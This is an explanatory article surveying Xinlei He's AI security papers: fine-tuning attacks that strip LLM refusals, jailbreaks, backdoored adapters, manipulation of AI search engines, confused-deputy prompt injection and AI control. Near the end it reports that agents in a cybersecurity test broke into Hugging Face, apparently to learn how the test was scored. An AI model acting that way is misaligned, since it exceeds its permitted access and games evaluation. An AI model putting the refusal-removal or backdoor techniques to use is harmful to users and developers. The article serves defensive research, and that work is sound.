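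The team answered the objection by letting detectors adapt. Adding a small number of labelled texts from the new setting improved ordinary detection by 13.2% on average, but improved identification of the model that wrote a text by only 3.7%. The team then tested what happens when a new language model appears and the detector's owner no longer has most of the old training data. Training only on the new model's text made the classifier forget the earlier models, and its average score was 0.599. Including a few old examples raised that to 0.663. Training on everything at once would have given 0.840, so the old examples closed only about a quarter of the gap.

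This partial answer helps a university that knows which new chatbot its students use and can collect samples from it. It does little against a model the university has never heard of, or against a student who edits the chatbot's text by hand, which the study did not test. Comparing detectors has also remained difficult. Three years after MGTBench, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, still describe evaluations as fragmented across datasets, preprocessing, attacks and metrics, and offer another shared platform with 12 kinds of attack.

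### From pictures to solid objects

Xinlei He's more recent work covers models that turn a photograph into a three-dimensional shape. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who has a reference photograph and a consumer 3D printer but no design skills. It covers objects that are dangerous as printed (such as knuckledusters), parts that would make a regulated item easier to copy, and replica weapons realistic enough to frighten someone.

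The team tested six models, some open and some commercial, on 114 original pictures and 943 altered versions that were blurred, taken from odd angles or disguised. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, used views from several sides to score how well each shape kept its harmful features, from 1 to 5. Five people rated 240 samples, and their ratings broadly agreed with the model's scores. Average scores on the original pictures ranged from 3.12 to 3.66, which means the shapes usually kept the overall form and proportions but lost fine details. Moderation flagged only three requests, or 0.28%, in the commercial evaluation.

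A high score does not mean that the object would work. The researchers printed some shapes and tested their strength and dimensions, but they chose these from the highest-scoring outputs. To check how much the models add to what is already online, they searched three public libraries of printable designs for 83 objects. They found something broadly similar for 86% of the objects, but an exact match for only 42%. The added risk is therefore greatest for copies of a particular object in a photograph.

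None of the defences worked well alone. Existing image moderators caught between 0% and 27.3% of the harmful inputs, because a picture of a dangerous part can look innocent. A moderator trained for the purpose did much better, with an F1 of 0.887, but wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless lookalikes. Training the 3D models to produce harmless outputs helped in some cases but did not transfer reliably between model types. Combining the defences let through less than 1% of the harmful shapes but also rejected 11% of the harmless material. That rate might be too high for a commercial service, although its users probably submit fewer borderline pictures than the benchmark contains.

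*IPV-Bench* (2026) tests methods that protect people in photographs from misuse by adding noise meant to keep the images from being turned into fake videos. Li and colleagues also compared these methods with plain random noise of the same maximum strength. On two of the four video generators, random noise disrupted the video at least as much as every purpose-built method. Protective noise was easier to see on smooth images, such as faces and open landscapes, than on detailed artworks, but it did not protect the smooth images any better.

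## What do the language-model papers mean by safety, and what did they find?

In most of Xinlei He's papers on language models, safety means that a model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, which Gong, Ran, Xinlei He and colleagues wrote for the NDSS security conference in February 2025, gives the clearest definition. It defines safety alignment as training that makes a model refuse such requests, and misalignment as any disruption or failure of that training. A person usually causes this kind of misalignment on purpose, although it can also happen by accident. Elsewhere in AI safety, "misalignment" often means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

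The paper starts from the observation that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who undoes the training can therefore use that knowledge without the expense of building a harmful model from scratch.

### Attackers, defenders and open models

The attacker in the NDSS paper can be anyone with access to the model. They want it to answer harmful requests directly while remaining as capable as before, and they want to spend as little as possible. A jailbreaker leaves the model unchanged and has to disguise the harmful request, which is unnecessary with a misaligned model.

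The developer defends the model, and its options depend on whether the model is open or closed. Anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama 2 and change its parameters. The developer has no control after release, so any defence must already be in the model. With a closed model, outsiders can only send queries or use the developer's fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the developer trains the model further on them. The developer can inspect those examples and repair the model afterwards.

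Gong and colleagues managed to weaken refusals in every model they tested.

### Filters and detoxification

A company can try to filter out harmful text before it reaches a model or a user. The team tested four filters on possible training material, users' requests and models' answers. The filters usually classified over 90% of safe text correctly, but they often missed harmful text. OpenAI's Moderation API detected harmful training material well but did much worse on requests and answers. GPTFuzz did well only on answers, and two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard did poorly on all three kinds of text. Some harmful examples got past two filters at once, and training a model on those examples was still enough to weaken its refusals.

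Developers of open models can instead try to remove harmful behaviour before release, which the paper calls detoxification. On Mistral, an open model from the French company of that name, a method called DINM cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, from 64% to 8%. But after an attack on the detoxified model, the rate rose to 82%. With another method, SOUL, Mistral's rate after an attack was lower, at 64%, the same as in the original model. On the other two main models, none of the three detoxification methods gave much protection against the strongest attack. Detoxification may help people who use a downloaded model as it is, but it does little to stop someone determined to change it.

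### How SSRD restores refusals

The paper's own defence, Self-Supervised Representation Defense (SSRD), is for closed models. It is a form of re-alignment, which restores a model's refusals after later training has weakened them.

A language model's internal representations of harmful requests differ from those of harmless ones. SSRD records the original model's representations of some harmful requests, then trains the changed model to produce the same ones:

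loss = (1/n) × Σ distance(changed model's representation, original model's representation),

where n is the number of requests. Suppose the original model represents a request as (2, −1) and the changed model represents it as (0.5, 1). Adding the absolute differences gives a distance of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and training pushes this towards zero. Real representations contain thousands of numbers.

Nobody has to write model answers for this, and SSRD needed only 50 harmful requests. The comparison method, ordinary fine-tuning on good behaviour, used 1,000 requests with safe answers. The researchers tried both on four attacked copies of each model. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among those copies:

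| Model | Original | After attack | After comparison method | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 42–90% | 64–67% | 0–26% |
| Beaver | 40% | 80–90% | 40–62% | 21–40% |
| Mistral | 64% | 80–96% | 75–78% | 81–85% |

SSRD had its best result on a Llama 2 copy, where it cut the attack success rate from 90% to 0% and lowered accuracy on general tests by 2.9 percentage points. The comparison method left that copy's attack success rate at 64% and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. On another Llama 2 copy, the comparison method raised the attack success rate from 42% to 67%. SSRD did less well on a third copy, where 26% of the harmful requests still succeeded and accuracy fell by 6 points.

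On Mistral, SSRD did worse than the comparison method in all four cases. The researchers blame Mistral's weak original safety training. SSRD copies the original model's reactions, and the original Mistral already answered most of the harmful requests, so there was less safe behavior to restore.

SSRD may be most useful to a company whose customers mean no harm. In one test, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 ordinary maths problems. This raised its score on a maths test from 23.1% to 28.7%, but it also raised its attack success rate from 2% to 10%. SSRD brought the attack success rate back to 2% and kept the maths score at 28.2%. The comparison method raised the attack success rate to about 61% and lowered the maths score to 8.9%.

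### How far to trust the numbers

The main safety test had only 50 questions, so each answer changes the attack success rate by two percentage points. The researchers averaged three runs of most methods, but they asked the same questions each time. A model that refuses all 50 could still plausibly comply with as many as 6% of similar requests. SSRD's disadvantage on Mistral was 4 to 7 points, or roughly two to four answers, although it appeared every time.

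The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the questions and the judge. An automated classifier from the HarmBench project judged 64% of the original Mistral's answers to the 50 questions harmful, while human judges put the figure at 76%. On the full set of 346 questions, the classifier's figure was 78%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on 400 answers that people had already labelled. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time, and JADES, the best judge, agreed 92.3% of the time. Errors of this size could account for a difference of a few points, but hardly for a fall from 90% to 0%.

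The models are also old, and small by current standards. The team repeated the SSRD test on Llama 3 and Qwen 2, both from 2024, and on a larger Llama 2. SSRD brought all three back to within three points of their original attack success rates, with almost no loss of accuracy.

More recent work is less encouraging about re-alignment in general. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six fine-tuning methods. Xinlei He is not an author, but several of his former co-authors are, including Yang Zhang and Michael Backes. The defender is a company that wants to use a model from an untrusted third party. SSRD requires a trustworthy original to compare the model with, and the company may not have one.

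The researchers tested safety with 1,900 questions and had three automated judges vote on each answer. The most effective re-alignment method overall was direct preference optimization, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same request and trains it to favour the good one. It restored only part of the lost safety and noticeably reduced the general ability of Llama 3.1, one of the two models re-aligned. Most attempts to weaken the refusals of the other model, Gemma 2, had failed, but three of the re-alignment methods then made it less safe. Re-aligning every downloaded model as a precaution could therefore make some that were already safe less so.

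*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals, although ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in the setting it tested. A company that checks customers' training data for harmful content should therefore also test the fine-tuned model.

### Jailbreaks

Companies also have to defend models whose parameters nobody has changed. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Sibo Yi, Yule Liu and colleagues including Xinlei He, organises the research on jailbreaking so that people can compare methods. It divides defences into two classes. Prompt-level defences work on the input, for example by detecting suspicious requests or altering them before they reach the model. Model-level defences, such as further safety training, change the model or how it produces answers.

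A jailbreak paper that Xinlei He co-wrote in November 2025 found that people could still bypass the safety training of widely used models.

### Add-ons, search engines and permissions

Refusals play little part in some of the other language-model papers. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, with Xinlei He as corresponding author, tried to protect people who download adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a language model's behaviour while leaving the original parameters alone. Where a layer of the model computes W₀x from an input x, the adapter adds a second term:

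y = W₀x + BAx.

W₀ might be a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter stores only 65,536 numbers for that layer, about 0.4% as many. Adapters therefore take little computation to train and are easy to share. By January 2024, the platform Hugging Face had more than 10,000 of them.

The attacker publishes an adapter with a backdoor. The backdoor is like the one in the video attack, except that text usually triggers it. The defender can see the adapter's numbers but doesn't know the trigger, the training data or even the adapter's purpose. PEFTGuard is a classifier trained on adapters known to be clean or backdoored. It tells them apart by their numbers alone, so nobody has to run the suspect adapter.

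Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters to test it. Detection was close to 100% accurate in most cases, and the classifier also detected some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. A platform would still need to know the false-alarm rate on its own uploads, because a 1% rate would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 clean adapters. The team also tried to remove backdoors. The best method, which mixes suspect parameters with clean ones, reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%.

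*The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examines the risk to users of seven live services that use a language model to answer questions from web pages. Xinlei He was again the corresponding author. The services may quote harmful content or send users to malicious websites. Asking about a web address directly increased the risk, while asking in ordinary language reduced it. In two case studies, one on a spoofed online document and one on phishing, the researchers found the services easy to deceive. The researchers' defence lowered the risk but also removed some of the information available to users.

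*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to check permissions before it answers or acts. An assistant with access to private files might read malicious instructions on a public web page and carry them out with its own privileges, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Li and colleagues gave each tool in a set of phone functions two permission labels, one for the type of data and one for reading or writing. The models were about 95% accurate on permitted tool requests.

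The researchers also used jailbreaks to try to bypass the models' checks, on a separate set of questions about dangerous knowledge. In the two larger models, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. Users with no permissions should be the easiest case, but with the smallest model their requests succeeded 6.5% of the time without a jailbreak and 9.1% with the most effective one. These attacks all came from the user, so they provide little evidence about instructions hidden in a web page.

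### Is AI safety a security problem?

All these papers treat safety as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Xinlei He and colleagues apply the same approach to the whole field in their 2025 survey *Artificial intelligence security and privacy*. They sort threats and countermeasures by whether they concern training or use, whether the system is centralised or distributed, and whether the model is conventional or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt). The recent incidents they mention include malicious code injection and data leakage, though data can also leak without an attacker.

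The main advantage of the security approach is that researchers have to state their assumptions. The NDSS paper makes clear that SSRD can help a company that controls its model but can't help one that has already released the parameters. Someone who only heard that SSRD "restores safety" might not realise this. The approach can also produce results that count against the researchers' own method, as it did on Mistral.

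The main objection is that a threat model with only human attackers leaves out systems that misbehave without being asked. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A filter for harmful requests would probably not have helped, because the harmful plan did not come from a user.

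A defender of the security approach can reply that a researcher can treat the AI itself as the adversary in a threat model. For an office assistant, the researcher could assume that it will try to finish its task by any means, can draw on everything in the files it has read, and can use every tool it has access to. The company would then limit those tools and have something other than the assistant check its actions. Researchers call this AI control.

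The reply works for the method in general, but some of the defences in these papers would need to change. Chain-of-Authorization has the model write its own permission check, and an adversarial model could write a false one. A conventional access system outside the model would not rely on that check. SSRD assumes that the original model behaved well. PEFTGuard inspects adapters from the outside, but it was trained on backdoors that the researchers had planted and labelled. It would be much harder to collect labelled examples of models that had developed unwanted goals on their own.

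An AI adversary's aims are also harder to identify. Criminals usually want money or information, and researchers can hire people to imitate them. But they have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour, so that part of the threat model is more of a guess.

### Xinlei He's public statements

Xinlei He does not appear to have commented publicly, in English or Chinese, on extinction risk, pausing AI development or how governments should regulate AI. A talk at the Guangzhou university on 1 November 2023, *Secure Self-supervised Learning*, covered technical work on privacy attacks, model stealing and copyright protection. The Chinese notice for the talk gives Xinlei He's name as 何新磊, which may help readers find later talks.

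In its introduction, the NDSS paper cites the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, as one reason to make language models' output safe. It doesn't discuss whether the law is good or should go further.
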